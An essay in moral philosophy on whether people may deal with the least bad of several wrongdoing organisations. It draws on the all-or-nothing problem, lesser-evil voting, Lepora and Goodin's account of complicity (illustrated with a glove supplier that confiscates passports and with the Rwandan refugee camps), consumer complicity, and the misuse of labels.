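The advice to Smith is for someone who is going to do wrong anyway. But many people choosing among organisations have no duty to deal with any of them and do no wrong by staying out. If someone may buy no shares at all, may they also buy shares in the worst company on the market?

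The all or nothing problem, which Joe Horton published in 2017, helps to answer this question. Two children are about to die. You can do nothing, or you can sacrifice both your arms to save either one child or both. It seems permissible to do nothing, because losing both arms is such a large sacrifice. It seems wrong to save only one child, because you could save the other with no further sacrifice. If both judgements are right, it seems to follow that someone who is not going to save both children ought to save neither. This is hard to believe, since it would discourage a person from saving a child's life.

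Horton's solution is that people who are willing to lose their arms to save one child can't use that loss as an excuse for not saving both. They ought to save both, and if they won't, they ought to do the next best thing and save one. Pummer finds two difficulties with this. It implies that nobody who makes a sacrifice to help others ever goes beyond their duty, because their willingness to make the sacrifice made it a duty. It also requires more of generous people than of selfish ones. If two people face the same choice and both keep their arms, only the one who was willing to lose them has acted wrongly.

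Pummer instead rejects the step from "doing nothing is permissible and saving one is wrong" to "if you won't save both, save neither". In another of Pummer's cases, you can press a button that saves a hundred children, or a second button that saves the same hundred and also another child's foot. Either button will drop you into a pit of burning coals. You may refuse to press either, and it would be wrong to press the first, because that would let a child lose a foot for no reason. But it would be absurd to tell someone who isn't going to save the foot that they must therefore let a hundred children die. Pummer concludes that you ought to save either everyone you can by making that sacrifice or nobody, but if you aren't going to save everyone, you may still do the next best thing.

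Muñoz, in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, explains why a wrong act can be no worse than a permissible one. Muñoz thinks permissibility depends on both the moral reasons for an act and a person's prerogative to avoid large sacrifices, so ranking the options on a single scale wouldn't always put the permissible ones above the wrong ones. If you would lose your arms by saving either one child or two, the prerogative makes it permissible to save neither, although there is more moral reason to save a child. It doesn't make it permissible to save one child instead of two, because you would lose your arms either way.

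Muñoz applies this to exploitation, using another of Horton's cases. Bob needs $1,000 for an operation to save his sight. A stranger offers him the money in return for 100 days in a sweatshop, working 16 hours a day without breaks. Bob would gladly accept, and the stranger could have permissibly kept the money, yet the offer seems wrong. Horton thinks that keeping the money is wrong too, because the stranger could have offered Bob decent conditions and still broken even. Muñoz replies that exploiters can't always break even. Even if the stranger can only give Bob the money, keep it, or send him to the sweatshop, the sweatshop offer still seems wrong. Similarly, a factory that hires desperate people on terrible terms may leave them better off than a company that never hires them, yet be the only one of the two that does wrong.

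The same reasoning supports the rule that a person may be free to deal with no organisation at all and still have a duty to choose the better one if they deal with any. Suppose two funds have the same fees and returns, but one invests in companies whose wrongs are far less serious. An investor may buy neither fund, but that freedom does not excuse buying the worse one. If the better fund pays much less, the investor can offer the lost money as an excuse. How good an excuse it is depends on how much money is at stake and how bad the worse fund is.

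The rule doesn't imply that someone who rejects the best organisation may always deal with the next best. Saving one child is clearly better than saving none, but dealing with a bad organisation may be worse than dealing with nobody. Pummer considers a person who gives up both arms to save a child's left arm, when the same sacrifice would also have saved another child's life. This may be so disrespectful to the child who dies that doing nothing would have been better. Buying from a firm that still holds its workers' passports, when a decent firm charges the same, could also be worse than buying nothing, but in this case because the money helps to keep the practice going. If so, a buyer who won't use the decent firm should buy from neither.

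### Arguments for refusing

Garcia Gibson uses "purism" for the view that one should never do evil, even to prevent a much greater evil. A purist may allow evil to happen but may not do any, not even tell a murderer a small lie to save the victim. Garcia Gibson knows of no philosopher who holds this view, although many students and religious people seem to. Philosophers who defend refusing the least bad option make narrower claims.

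Alan Gewirth, for example, argued that some rights are absolute. In his best-known case, terrorists will explode a nuclear bomb in a city unless a lawyer called Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth thought Abrams should refuse, and that the terrorists alone would be responsible for the deaths in the city, because their free choice comes between his refusal and the explosion. A hospital could reason similarly that if it drops Firm B and the firm mistreats its workers in response, only the firm is to blame. Garcia Gibson objects that if a driver is about to run over a deaf and blind pedestrian on purpose, a bystander who can easily push the pedestrian out of the way must do so, even though the driver would be the killer. This convincingly answers the claim that another person's choice removes all responsibility, but it doesn't show that Abrams should torture his mother.

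Another argument for refusal is that a lesser evil is certain to be done but may not prevent the greater one. Garcia Gibson replies that people should weigh the probabilities, as with any other risk. But people overestimate their chances of success, especially when they stand to gain. Garcia Gibson answers that bias also distorts judgements about which acts are evil. A politician who is a thief might persuade herself that punishing thieves is wrong. If she is a purist, she will then let crime flourish, but if she accepts lesser evils, she will punish thieves anyway. The example shows that both kinds of judgement can go wrong, but not that they do so equally often. A buyer who stays with a bad supplier in order to reform it is making the kind of hopeful prediction that deserves suspicion. Garcia Gibson agrees that someone who has no idea of the probabilities should avoid the certain evil.

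Bernard Williams gave a different argument in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, a chemist with a young family, can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. A utilitarian would tell George to take it. Williams objected that George's opposition is one of the commitments his life is built around, and shouldn't be treated as just one more preference to add to the total. He argued that requiring George to drop it whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would have the best outcome is an attack on his integrity.

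Garcia Gibson argues that refusing a lesser evil can damage integrity too. If George cares about the people these weapons could kill, he also fails to act on his values when he leaves the job to a more eager chemist. This is a good reply to someone who refuses in order to feel morally clean. But on this view integrity depends on how many of a person's values an act serves, while Williams was concerned with whether a person's actions still come from their own convictions. If George took the job and worked slowly, he would still spend his career developing weapons he abhors. Williams's argument therefore has most force for someone choosing an employer, and much less for a hospital's purchasing officer, for whom an order for gloves is one brief task among many.

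Hill (2012), in *Moral purity and the lesser evil*, first published in 1983, points out that in a morally perfect world nobody would have to decide whether to do a lesser evil to stop someone else from doing a greater one. Garcia Gibson reports that Hill thinks people should do the lesser evil only if it prevents a substantially greater one. Hill's reasons are that people want to treat each other with respect and care, and want their acts to express their values. They also need some idea of what their duties will be, which they can't have if they must always be ready to prevent evil. Love and friendship also depend on nearly unconditional commitments. It would be hard to trust a friend who promised not to beat you unless doing so would prevent a worse beating elsewhere.

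Garcia Gibson replies that doing nothing disrespects the victims of the greater evil and expresses one's values no better than choosing the lesser evil does. Garcia Gibson accepts Hill's points about predictable duties and friendship, but thinks politicians give up these protections when they take the job, just as they give up the right to favour their relatives. Even if this is correct, Hill's limit still applies to voters, shoppers and graduates, who have not taken such a job.

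The reply about respect is also too quick. Suppose someone will torture two people unless you torture a third. Terrance McConnell argued that the third person would have a much stronger complaint against you than the other two would if you refused. Garcia Gibson agrees about this case, and also thinks it would be wrong to kill one person to save five. Garcia Gibson explains that the torture and the killing are the greater evils, so these cases are no exception to the rule that one should choose the lesser evil. But if every good objection to an act makes it a greater evil, the rule gives much less guidance than it seemed to.

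In her 1964 essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, Hannah Arendt warned that people who get used to choosing lesser evils soon forget that they chose an evil. She had in mind officials who kept their posts under the Nazis, arguing that someone worse would replace them. The regime introduced its measures against the Jews gradually, and people went along with each one because refusing might have made things worse, until nothing worse was possible.

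One answer is to take steps to remember. A hospital that buys from Firm B can record its reasons and set a date to review them. But remembering would not have been enough for the officials. They could have remembered every earlier measure and still judged each time, perhaps correctly, that refusing would make matters worse. Their mistake was to judge the measures one at a time. Someone who expects a series of such choices should decide at the start what they will refuse to do.

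Avishai Margalit proposes a limit of this kind in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010). He favours most political compromises, including some unjust ones that bring peace. But he calls an agreement rotten if it establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, meaning one of cruelty and humiliation that doesn't treat people as human beings. He thinks nobody should make a rotten agreement, whatever the benefits, and counts the 1938 Munich Agreement with Hitler as an example.

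Britain's alliance with Stalin in 1941 is a hard case for this view, because Stalin's regime was also inhuman and had by then killed far more people than Hitler's. *The Lesser Evil*, a chapter comparing the two, begins with Stuart Hampshire's remark that they differed in the evil they planned as well as in the evil they achieved. Margalit thinks Churchill was right to side with Stalin. In his view, Stalin did terrible evil while claiming to act for all humanity, but Hitler denied that all people share a common humanity, which was an attack on morality itself.

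Margalit sides with the less evil of two monstrous regimes, so he accepts that even such regimes can differ in how evil they are. This doesn't commit him to the lesser-evil principle. He compares the regimes by the kind of evil and not by the number of victims, and he makes an exception only because he thinks Hitler's evil was of a uniquely bad kind. A company that sells equipment to a prison camp couldn't use this exception to defend itself by saying that its competitor would sell more. Few glove suppliers come near Margalit's limit, and a buyer who wants to exclude a whole industry needs a different argument.

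### Voting for a flawed party

Elections are a good test of these arguments, because most voters dislike something about every party and can easily stay at home. Julia Maskivker, writing for Good Authority during the 2016 American presidential campaign, compared voting to helping a stranger. A motorist who sees a pedestrian having an epileptic attack on an empty road should stop and call for help, because this takes little effort and matters a great deal. Maskivker argued that voting carefully is a similarly easy way to rescue society from bad government. Voters who support a hopeless candidate to keep a clear conscience may help the worse of the two main candidates to win, which harms everyone else. *On the Moral Duties of Voters* (2024) argues similarly that people who suffer under the worse government could reasonably reject moral purity as an excuse for abstaining. But abstention can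 be justified if the election isn't competitive, if the voter can't tell which option is better, or if voting is likely to do more harm than good.

One objection is that one vote almost never changes the result. Ridge (2021), in *Voting for Less than the Best*, cites an estimate that in the 2008 presidential election an average American had a 1 in 60 million chance of casting the deciding vote. The chance was about 1 in 10 million in swing states and 1 in a billion in safe ones. The expected value of a vote is this chance multiplied by how much better one candidate is than the other, minus the cost of voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* (2016) uses the example of a candidate who would do a trillion dollars more good than the other. At 1 in 60 million, a vote for that candidate would be worth about $17,000 before costs. But on other models,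 if either candidate has a lead, a vote is worth far less than a millionth of a penny. These values assume that the voter has correctly identified the better candidate.

In *Voting as a Duty of Common Pursuit*, Maskivker replies that an act can be a duty because it belongs to a set of acts that together do a lot of good. If a man attacks a passenger on a train and no single bystander can stop him, the bystanders still have a duty to stop him together. This is a better argument than Maskivker's 2016 one, that people should act as they would wish everyone to act. Ridge points out that this principle seems to support voting for the hopeless candidate, who would win if everyone voted that way. The argument from joint action avoids this problem because a voter can ask which group of people has a realistic chance of keeping the worse candidate out.

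Maskivker's argument leaves out who has to compromise. In *Voters’ moral burdens, political equality, and resistance to far-right populism*, Mráz considers left-leaning voters in the first round of the 2022 French presidential election. They could vote for Jean-Luc Mélenchon, who was closer to their convictions, or for Emmanuel Macron, who had a better chance of defeating Marine Le Pen. Mráz argues that people with one reasonable political outlook are not being treated as political equals if they have to give up their convictions at election after election while others can vote for what they believe in. This is especially unfair if they have also suffered injustice or done most of the work of fighting it. Mráz says the argument would apply equally to right-leaning voters if the threat came from the far left.

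But Mráz doesn't think this unfairness always excuses them. They have a strong duty to vote for the lesser evil if doing so is a way of rescuing democracy, although other considerations could outweigh this duty. Mráz counts voting as a rescue when the threat is serious and imminent, voting is an effective way to avert it, no easier way is available, and the burden on the voter is not unreasonable. When these conditions hold, having to do more than their fair share doesn't cancel the duty, just as a country may not turn away refugees in urgent danger on the grounds that its neighbours have taken too few. When they don't hold, voters who have done more than their share may abstain or vote for the candidate they believe in, unless they have another strong reason not to.

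This position is more plausible than a general duty to vote for the lesser evil, because it doesn't treat every election as an emergency. But the claim that democracy is in danger often comes from a party that wants votes. Mráz warns that parties abuse talk of rescuing democracy, and that established politicians can use it to blame voters for a threat the politicians allowed to grow. So voters have to check for themselves whether the threat is real.

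### Does accepting the least bad stop it improving?

If party leaders can count on a group's votes as the lesser evil, they have little reason to offer that group anything. Suppose we could score parties for corruption from 0 to 100, and one of the two main parties stays at 90. If voters always choose the less corrupt party, the other one can win with a score of 89. Ridge notes that two dominant parties can also keep better ones from emerging, because people are afraid of wasting their votes.

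This is a serious problem in a two-party system, but how serious depends on how weak the competition is. If a third party with a score of 40 had a real chance of winning, the party at 89 would have to improve a great deal. Similarly, if a hospital has six suppliers that can all improve, and it can see what they are doing, always choosing the least bad gives each supplier a reason to do better than the others.

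Where competition is weak, refusing to support the lesser evil can put pressure on it, but refusing is risky. *On the Moral Duties of Voters* acknowledges that supporting a small party may do more good over several elections than voting tactically, if the party has a reasonable chance of growing. In the meantime the worst party may win and harm people who didn't choose to take that risk. A threat to refuse also has to be believable. Firm B's managers know that a hospital can't operate without gloves, so they won't believe a threat to buy none.

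One can often accept the least bad option and still press for a better one. The hospital can give Firm B a short contract, make renewal depend on the audits, and help another supplier meet its standards. Voters can vote for the lesser evil and campaign for better candidates during the rest of the term. Mráz adds that ranked ballots make the choice less painful, and that voters who do nothing between elections may be partly responsible for facing the same choice again, unless they are themselves victims of injustice.

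## How much of an organisation's wrong falls on those who deal with it?

Some people will call a hospital complicit just because it buys gloves from Firm B, which took its workers' passports. Whether they are right depends on a distinction that everyday use of the word tends to blur.

Guilt by association means condemning someone for a connection to a wrongdoer, whether or not they contributed to the wrong. Complicity requires a contribution, or at least a potential one. Suppose the hospital's director plays tennis every week with the owner of Firm B, while its purchasing officer has never met anyone from the firm. The director has the closer connection, but the purchasing officer's orders help keep the factory running.

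### Associates, contributors and co-principals

The most detailed account of these differences is *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by Chiara Lepora, a doctor with the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), and the philosopher Robert Goodin. They sort the people connected to a wrong by whether their acts are part of it, contribute to it, or do neither.

People whose acts are part of the wrong are co-principals. At Firm B they include the personnel officer who collected the passports and the colleague who locked the cabinet. They did different things to carry out a shared plan. Lepora and Goodin don't count this as complicity, because co-principals do the wrong themselves.

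Complicit contributors help a wrongdoer from outside by making the wrong possible, easier or more tempting. For example, a thief may steal a painting only because a dealer is ready to sell it. Some contributors are collaborators, who go along with the wrongdoer's plan without adopting it as their own. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is a collaborator, although nobody would blame the teller.

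Non-contributors are connected to the wrong but don't affect it. They may condone it by forgiving it, connive at it by looking the other way, consort with the wrongdoer, or just be close by. Any of these can become complicity if it has an effect. If thieves steal again because they have learned that a neighbour never reports them, the neighbour's silence has contributed to the new theft.

The threshold for complicity is low. A person must contribute voluntarily, knowing that the act contributes and that what it contributes to is wrong. Culpable ignorance of either fact counts as knowledge. The person doesn't have to want the wrong to succeed or take part in it. Lepora and Goodin compare this to giving money to a Boy Scout at the door, which contributes to the troop's project without making the donor a Scout. Someone who meets the conditions has "a case to answer", but may have a very good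 answer.

### A formula for blame

Lepora and Goodin make blame for complicity depend on four factors: how bad the main wrong was, how responsible the person was for contributing, how much they contributed, and how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. An online summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives the whole equation:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

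Badness here describes the wrong, not the wrongdoer. In one of the book's examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim shoots her. Jim does the worse thing, but under duress, so Sam is more to blame. Laypeople often judge such cases differently. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* reports studies in which people blamed the person who carried out a crime more than the person who solicited it, although criminal law doesn't treat the person who carries out a crime as inherently more culpable.

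Responsibility depends on whether the person acted voluntarily, whether they knew or should have known that they were contributing, and whether they knew or should have known that the main act was wrong. If any of these conditions is not met, the person bears no responsibility and therefore no blame.

Contribution has six elements, and the most important is centrality, or how much the wrong depends on the act. Lepora and Goodin judge this in advance by considering the ways the wrong might happen and asking in what share of them the act would be necessary, giving more weight to the likelier ones. If an assassin's gun jams one time in twenty, the back-up assassin's shot is needed in about a twentieth of cases. Proximity is how close the act is to the wrong in the chain of causes, so an act contributes less if many choices and accidents lie between them. An act contributes more if it can't be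 undone, if it is one of a series, if the person helped to plan the wrong, or if the person and the wrongdoer adjust to each other as they go.

Shared purpose also comes in degrees, depending on how far the two people's aims overlap, how strongly the helper holds the shared aim, and whether the helper acts on it.

The formula can be applied to Firm B by assuming that the confiscation has a badness of 6 out of 10. A buyer who knows about the confiscation and disapproves of it places an order while the firm still holds the passports. The buyer's responsibility is full, or 1, shared purpose is 0, and contribution is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blame is then 1 × 6 × 0.05, or 0.3. A transport manager at the firm drives new workers from the airport to the office that takes their passports. The manager is as responsible as the buyer and disapproves as much, but has a contribution of 0.4 and so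 scores 2.4. The personnel officer gets no score, because the formula is for accomplices and the officer is a co-principal.

These figures do not show that the manager is eight times as blameworthy as the buyer, because nobody can measure a contribution of 0.05 precisely. If the buyer's true figure lies between 0.02 and 0.1, and the manager's between 0.3 and 0.5, the manager is between three and twenty-five times as blameworthy. The manager comes out worse anywhere in those ranges, so the order of the two is much more reliable than the ratio. The scores also can't be added together to make eight such buyers equal one manager, and they aren't shares of a fixed total, so finding another accomplice doesn't reduce anyone's blame.

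The second half of the formula also depends on the choice of scale. If the buyer secretly likes dealing with a workforce that can't leave, and we score this shared purpose at 2, the buyer's total rises from 0.3 to 2.3, almost level with the manager's. But Lawford-Smith reports in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?* that Lepora and Goodin score contribution from 0 to 100. On that scale the buyer's total rises from 30 to 32 and the manager's is 240, so the same attitude hardly matters. The equation also doesn't multiply shared purpose by badness, so sharing a pickpocket's aim could add as much blame as sharing a murderer's, unless the score for purpose already reflects how bad the purpose is.

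A review of *On Complicity and Compromise* in *Ethics & International Affairs* calls the framework "a bit clunky" but useful. It is most useful as a list of questions, though the multiplication does capture the important point that a small contribution to a terrible wrong can deserve as much blame as a large contribution to a minor one.

### Older ways of sorting accomplices

Catholic moral theologians worked on the same problem long before, and their standard terms go back largely to Alphonsus Liguori in the eighteenth century. Formal cooperation means helping with a wrong while willing it, and material cooperation means helping without willing it. The tradition forbids all formal cooperation but allows some material cooperation for a serious enough reason. The reason must be stronger if the help is proximate, meaning close to the wrong act, than if it is remote. The transport manager's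 help is proximate, while a bank that gave Firm B an ordinary loan years ago helped only remotely.

These distinctions correspond roughly to shared purpose and proximity in Lepora and Goodin's framework. The main disagreement is over sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, which increases blame under their formula, whereas the Catholic tradition rules out any act that involves it. No shortage of gloves could justify a hospital in buying from Firm B *because* captive workers never miss a shift, so the Catholic rule seems better than the formula here.

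Thomas Aquinas listed nine ways of sharing in another person's wrong when discussing who must make restitution for it. Mellema (2008), in *Professional Ethics and Complicity in Wrongdoing*, applies the list to working life and argues that some of the nine ways are more serious than others. The table applies the nine ways to Firm B, and its last column follows Mellema's view of whether each kind of accomplice is responsible for the outcome.

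| Way of sharing | Example | Responsible for the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Command | A director orders staff to take the passports | Almost certainly |
| Participation | A second officer joins in collecting them | Almost certainly |
| Counsel | A consultant explains how to keep workers from leaving | Normally |
| Consent | The board gives the approval that managers think they need | Normally |
| Flattery | Another factory owner praises the scheme | Seldom |
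| Receiving | A clerk covers for the officer afterwards | Seldom |
| Silence | A visiting doctor finds out and keeps quiet | Seldom |
| Not preventing | A compliance officer with the power and duty to stop it does nothing | Sometimes |
| Not denouncing | A trade body remarks only that its other members do things differently | Seldom |

The list groups together people whom Lepora and Goodin separate, since participation makes someone what they call a co-principal, while silence may contribute nothing. It also omits paying the wrongdoer, as a buyer does. Calling an order for gloves a kind of consent or silence would leave out the effect of the money.

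The entries about covering up and failing to denounce raise a problem of timing. A review of *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, Mellema's later book, points out that nobody can contribute to a wrong that is already over. The clerk who covers for the officer contributes to a different wrong, the officer's escape from justice. For the same reason, a hospital that orders gloves after Firm B has returned the passports can't be complicit in the confiscation. It could be complicit in a later confiscation if the managers learned from its order that customers don't care.

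### Moral taint

Mellema thinks that accomplices who aren't responsible for the outcome may still be morally tainted. The idea comes from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who held that a wrong can affect the integrity of people who had no part in bringing it about. Appiah thought that the Holocaust tainted ordinary Germans who bore no responsibility for it, and that apartheid tainted people who held shares in companies doing business in South Africa. He thought such people should feel shame but not guilt, because guilt is for things one is responsible for.

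This is the strongest reason to think that association matters in itself, and it explains why someone might sell shares in a company when the sale won't change anything. But taint seems to spread too easily. In Mellema's example, a son's terrible crime taints his whole family. His sister may well feel ashamed, but she did not choose her brother, and it would be cruel to hold her shame against her.

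A narrower version avoids this. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, reads Appiah as saying that taint makes sense only as a tension between a person's moral identity and what they *choose* to be associated with. That tension arises for the shareholder but not for the sister. On this reading, taint gives people a reason to distance themselves from wrongdoers when they can, which is also the advice Mellema draws from it. It gives outsiders much less reason to penalise tainted people, and no scale for comparing how tainted two customers are.

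### Purchases that make no difference

Most buyers are much smaller than a hospital, and it is not obvious that they contribute anything. Katz compares two shoppers. Aisha finds a dress on a market cart, and the seller, Bob, tells her that child slaves made it in a factory he owns. Carla finds a similar dress at Big Box, a national chain, and learns that child slaves made that one too. Bob may notice the lost sale if Aisha walks away, but nothing changes if Carla does, because Big Box expects sales to fluctuate and plans for unsold stock. Complicity can't require making a difference, because then Carla could buy the dress with a clear conscience, and so could Aisha if she shopped at Big Box instead.

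One reply appeals to probability. If a shop orders a hundred more shirts after every hundred sales, only one sale in each hundred triggers an order. Lawford-Smith uses this kind of case, which comes from Shelly Kagan, to argue that regular shoppers should expect some of their purchases to cause injustice. A hundred purchases, each with a 1 in 100 chance of triggering an order, will trigger one on average, though the chance of triggering at least one is only about 63 per cent.

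Mark Budolfson objects that real supply chains have buffers. Katz repeats his example of a producer who makes 20,000 shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. The producer would make more if sales reached 18,000, but they never have. A customer's chance of triggering that increase is therefore far below 1 in 18,000.

Katz accepts this and argues that people can contribute to a result without making a difference to it. Suppose ten thousand strangers each throw a rock at a man, all the rocks hit him at once, and ten would have been enough to kill him. No single thrower made a difference, but it would be very odd to conclude that none of them helped to kill him. Similarly, if a motion needs three votes and gets four, no single vote was necessary, yet each belongs to a group of three that would have been enough. Lepora and Goodin make a similar point about firing squads, where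 each marksman's shot is "potentially essential" because it would have been needed if the other guns had jammed.

So Carla is complicit, but only slightly. The formula multiplies the horror of child slavery by her tiny contribution, so the product may be tiny too. Katz then asks whether she may still buy from Big Box if a fair-trade shop sells an equally good dress. If the price is the same, buying from Big Box is wrong, since nothing counts in favour of it. If the fair-trade dress costs three times as much and Carla has little money and a daughter starting school, buying from Big Box may not be wrong, all things considered. Katz is unsure about the case where she can afford the higher price but would rather spend the money on something else.

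Lawford-Smith uses the same framework and reaches nearly the opposite result on contribution. Purchases are seldom central, and shoppers don't plan sweatshops, but they usually can't undo the effect of a purchase and they shop repeatedly, so Lawford-Smith expects consumers to get a high score. The disagreement comes from Lepora and Goodin's use of a weighted average to combine the six elements. Suppose a shopper scores 0 for centrality, 30 for proximity, 80 for irreversibility, 90 for repetition, 0 for planning and 10 for responsiveness. With equal weights the average is 35 out of 100, only just below the transport manager's 40. That is hard to believe, because if an act has almost no effect, it shouldn't matter much that the effect is irreversible. It would be better to let centrality limit the whole score, as Katz in effect does.

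Katz also offers reasons to avoid complicity that don't depend on its effects. Buying the dress may conflict with Carla's own convictions, make her more indifferent to wrongdoing in general, and express disregard for the people who made it. Katz classes such disregard as a kind of offence rather than a clear moral wrong. Mills and Saprai (2018), in *Commercial Boycotting and Conscientious Breach of Contract*, similarly base the right to boycott on conscience and integrity. They argue that if a boycott were permissible only when likely to work, each person's right to join it would depend on what everybody else did.

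### Joining in, and merely trading

Christopher Kutz avoids the problem of tiny effects by basing complicity on participation. On his view, people who intentionally take part in a collective wrong are accountable for it, whatever difference they made. His main example is the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War. The city would have burned even if any single crew had not flown, but each crew meant to do its part in the raid.

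This works well for bomber crews but badly for shoppers. Carla wants a dress and is not trying to help Big Box make a profit. Nor is she acting together with its other customers, most of whom she will never meet. Adrienne Martin argues that she joins a group of consumers whose function is to signal demand, but Katz replies that people rarely shop with that aim.

Lawford-Smith objects instead that Kutz's view spreads accountability too widely. Suppose Manu hears that his colleagues want to play rugby in the park, and he clears the pitch for them by shouting at some picnickers and spitting in their salad. He did it for the sake of the game, so he has a part in it. But Kutz seems committed to holding the players accountable for the spitting too, even though they knew nothing about it.

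A third view requires neither a shared aim nor that each person be a cause of the outcome. *Being implicated* (Björnsson 2021) argues that guilt over an outcome is fitting if a person's failure to care enough is part of its normal explanation. Customers' indifference is a large part of why slave-made dresses sell. If Carla shares that indifference, she may be implicated even though her own purchase changed nothing. This fits the intuition about her better than Kutz's view does, but it makes her guilt depend on what she cares about, which a campaigner outside the shop can't see.

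At the other extreme, the essay *Against Market Complicity* argues that people don't become responsible for decisions they have no power to make just because they do business with those who make them. On this view, people who buy sweatshop goods are not guilty of abusing workers, and employers are not guilty if their staff use company health insurance to end a pregnancy.

This is right about transfer. Firm B's managers decided to take the passports, and buying gloves doesn't make that decision the customer's. But Lepora and Goodin's view doesn't require any transfer, because it holds buyers responsible for their own act of placing an order that could help the practice continue. The argument from lack of power also fails for customers who have power. Lawford-Smith makes an exception for the few rich clients of a fashion house, who can influence how it makes its clothes. A hospital that buys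 a tenth of Firm B's gloves is more like those clients than like Carla, because it can make the return of the passports a condition of the contract. If it never asks for this, it can't excuse itself by saying it lacked power.

### Wrong, and still the right choice

Mellema holds that contributing to another's wrong is always blameworthy, according to a summary of his 2016 book. Lepora and Goodin disagree because they think stronger reasons can outweigh complicity, though it always counts against an act, much as breaking a promise does on Ross's view. Their book begins with a case from Lepora's own work. In a war-torn country, a young soldier asked her whether he should use condoms when committing rape, and she said yes. Her answer might have made her complicit in a rape, but it might also have spared the victim a fatal infection.

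Their longest example is the refugee camps that followed the Rwandan genocide of 1994, in which between half a million and a million people died. More than two million Rwandans fled the country, and many settled in vast camps in Tanzania and what was then Zaire. The defeated army and militias that had carried out the genocide came with them and took control of the camps. They diverted aid, recruited and trained fighters, killed opponents, and used the refugees as human shields.

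Lepora and Goodin take the use of human shields as the main wrong and sort those around it by their part in it. The militia leaders were co-principals. The government of Zaire was a collaborator, because it let the fighters cross the border with heavy weapons. Some individual aid workers may only have connived, like the nurse who said, "I close my eyes and I treat people." But the aid organisations could not claim to have overlooked anything, because they knew who ran the camps, and they knew or should have known that the militias would take some of whatever they supplied. They were complicit because they helped to sustain the wrong, though they neither wanted it nor joined in it.

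The aid organisations were not equally complicit. The most serious contribution was setting up the camps without separating fighters from civilians, because this let the militias hide among the refugees, and separating them later was practically impossible. The United Nations refugee agency also had the camp leaders compile the lists for food distribution and let them choose the 300 guards it hired to improve security. A charity that brought clean water contributed much less. Its help was potentially essential to the abuse only if the militias diverted it and might have needed it to carry on.

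In July 1994 cholera broke out in the camps around Goma, in Zaire, and killed tens of thousands of people. Aid agencies brought medical help at the height of the epidemic, which also strengthened the militias. Lepora and Goodin think the agencies contributed to a grave wrong, despite their good intentions, but were right to do so because leaving would have been worse. They also think aid organisations should refuse to intervene when the harm they contribute to outweighs the good they do.

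That balance can shift while an organisation stays in the same place doing the same work. The epidemic passed, but the militias kept control, and MSF's *Deadlock in the Rwandan Refugee Crisis* later described the refugees' return as virtually at a standstill. Emergency relief was turning into long-term support for a population under the militias' control. MSF split over how to respond, with its French section pulling out of the camps in November 1994 while other sections stayed into 1995 and pressed for changes from inside.

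## When is a label enough to judge by?

The aid agencies around Goma knew who ran the camps. A hospital choosing a glove supplier usually knows far less about the firms, and a graduate reading job advertisements knows even less. Many people therefore start from a label, such as "arms company" or "polluter", and some judge by the label alone.

A label is enough to show that an organisation does serious wrong if doing that wrong is part of what the label means. Anyone who learns that a firm is a slave trader knows that it does something terrible, because slave traders by definition trade in slaves. Some arms companies, however, sell bombs to governments that drop them on civilians, while others sell helmets. Learning that a firm is an arms company may therefore make it more likely that the firm does grave wrong, but isn't enough to show that it does.

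### Two opposite mistakes

In 2012 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, described a common misuse of labels that he called the noncentral fallacy. People commit it when they judge an untypical member of a category as they would a typical one, without checking whether the reason for that judgement still holds. *The Central Fallacy*, an essay that restates Alexander's argument, uses the word "criminal", which makes people think of someone like Al Capone, who lies, cheats and steals for his own benefit. Alexander's own example was Martin Luther King, who broke laws while protesting against segregation. Someone who opposes a statue of King because he was a criminal is right that he broke the law, but people despise criminals because most of them harm others for selfish reasons, and King didn't.

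The same argument about Firm A, whose parent group makes military equipment, would go like this:

1. Arms companies deserve condemnation, because they sell weapons to governments that use them on civilians.
2. Firm A's parent group is an arms company.
3. Therefore, Firm A's parent group deserves condemnation.

If the group makes stretchers and field kitchens, it fits the label in the first step of the argument but not the reason behind that step, so the conclusion doesn't follow. If it makes cluster bombs for a government that is shelling towns, it fits both the label and the reason.

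Recognising the form of such an argument is not enough reason to reject it. *Defending the non central fallacy* points out that the critic also has to show that the argument stops being convincing once it is laid out in this way. If campaigners call a factory a thief because it kept back a week's wages, the argument is still convincing. Theft is wrong because it takes what belongs to someone else, and the factory did that, even if its managers are not typical thieves because nobody broke into anything. A pacifist who rejects stretcher makers doesn't commit the fallacy either, if the pacifist thinks that equipping any army is wrong. That is a disagreement about the first step of the argument, which the hospital can't settle by finding out more about stretchers.

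The opposite mistake is to ignore real differences because nobody is innocent. *The Fallacy of Gray* (Yudkowsky, 2008) discusses people who notice that everyone is some shade of grey and conclude that nobody is better than anyone else. It opens with an exchange from Marc Stiegler's novel *David's Sling*, in which one character answers that this merely replaces a two-colour view of the world with a one-colour view. The ancient Stoics also held that all wrongs are equal, but they had an argument about what it is to act wrongly. The fallacy relies only on how common wrongdoing is, which can't show how serious anyone's wrongs are. For example, if two people were injured at one factory last year and two hundred at another, neither factory has a clean record, but the second has a much worse one.

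One buyer can easily make both mistakes. The hospital might reject Firm A for being an arms company, then learn that Firm B took passports and Firm C hides its records. It might then decide that all three are equally bad and buy the cheapest gloves.

### What a label adds to an audit

A label can also be evidence, just as a patient's age is evidence about heart disease. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 per cent of the firms in some category commit grave abuses, and that an audit catches 80 per cent of the abusers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other firms. The same method works for any other figures.

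Out of 1,000 such firms, 300 are abusers, and the audit flags 240 of them and passes 60. It also flags 70 of the 700 other firms and passes 630. So 60 of the 690 firms that pass, or 8.7 per cent, are abusers. In a category where only 5 per cent of firms are abusers, the audit passes 10 abusers and 855 other firms out of every 1,000, so 1.2 per cent of the firms that pass are abusers.

| Abusers in the category | Chance of abuse after a clean audit | Chance of abuse after a flag |
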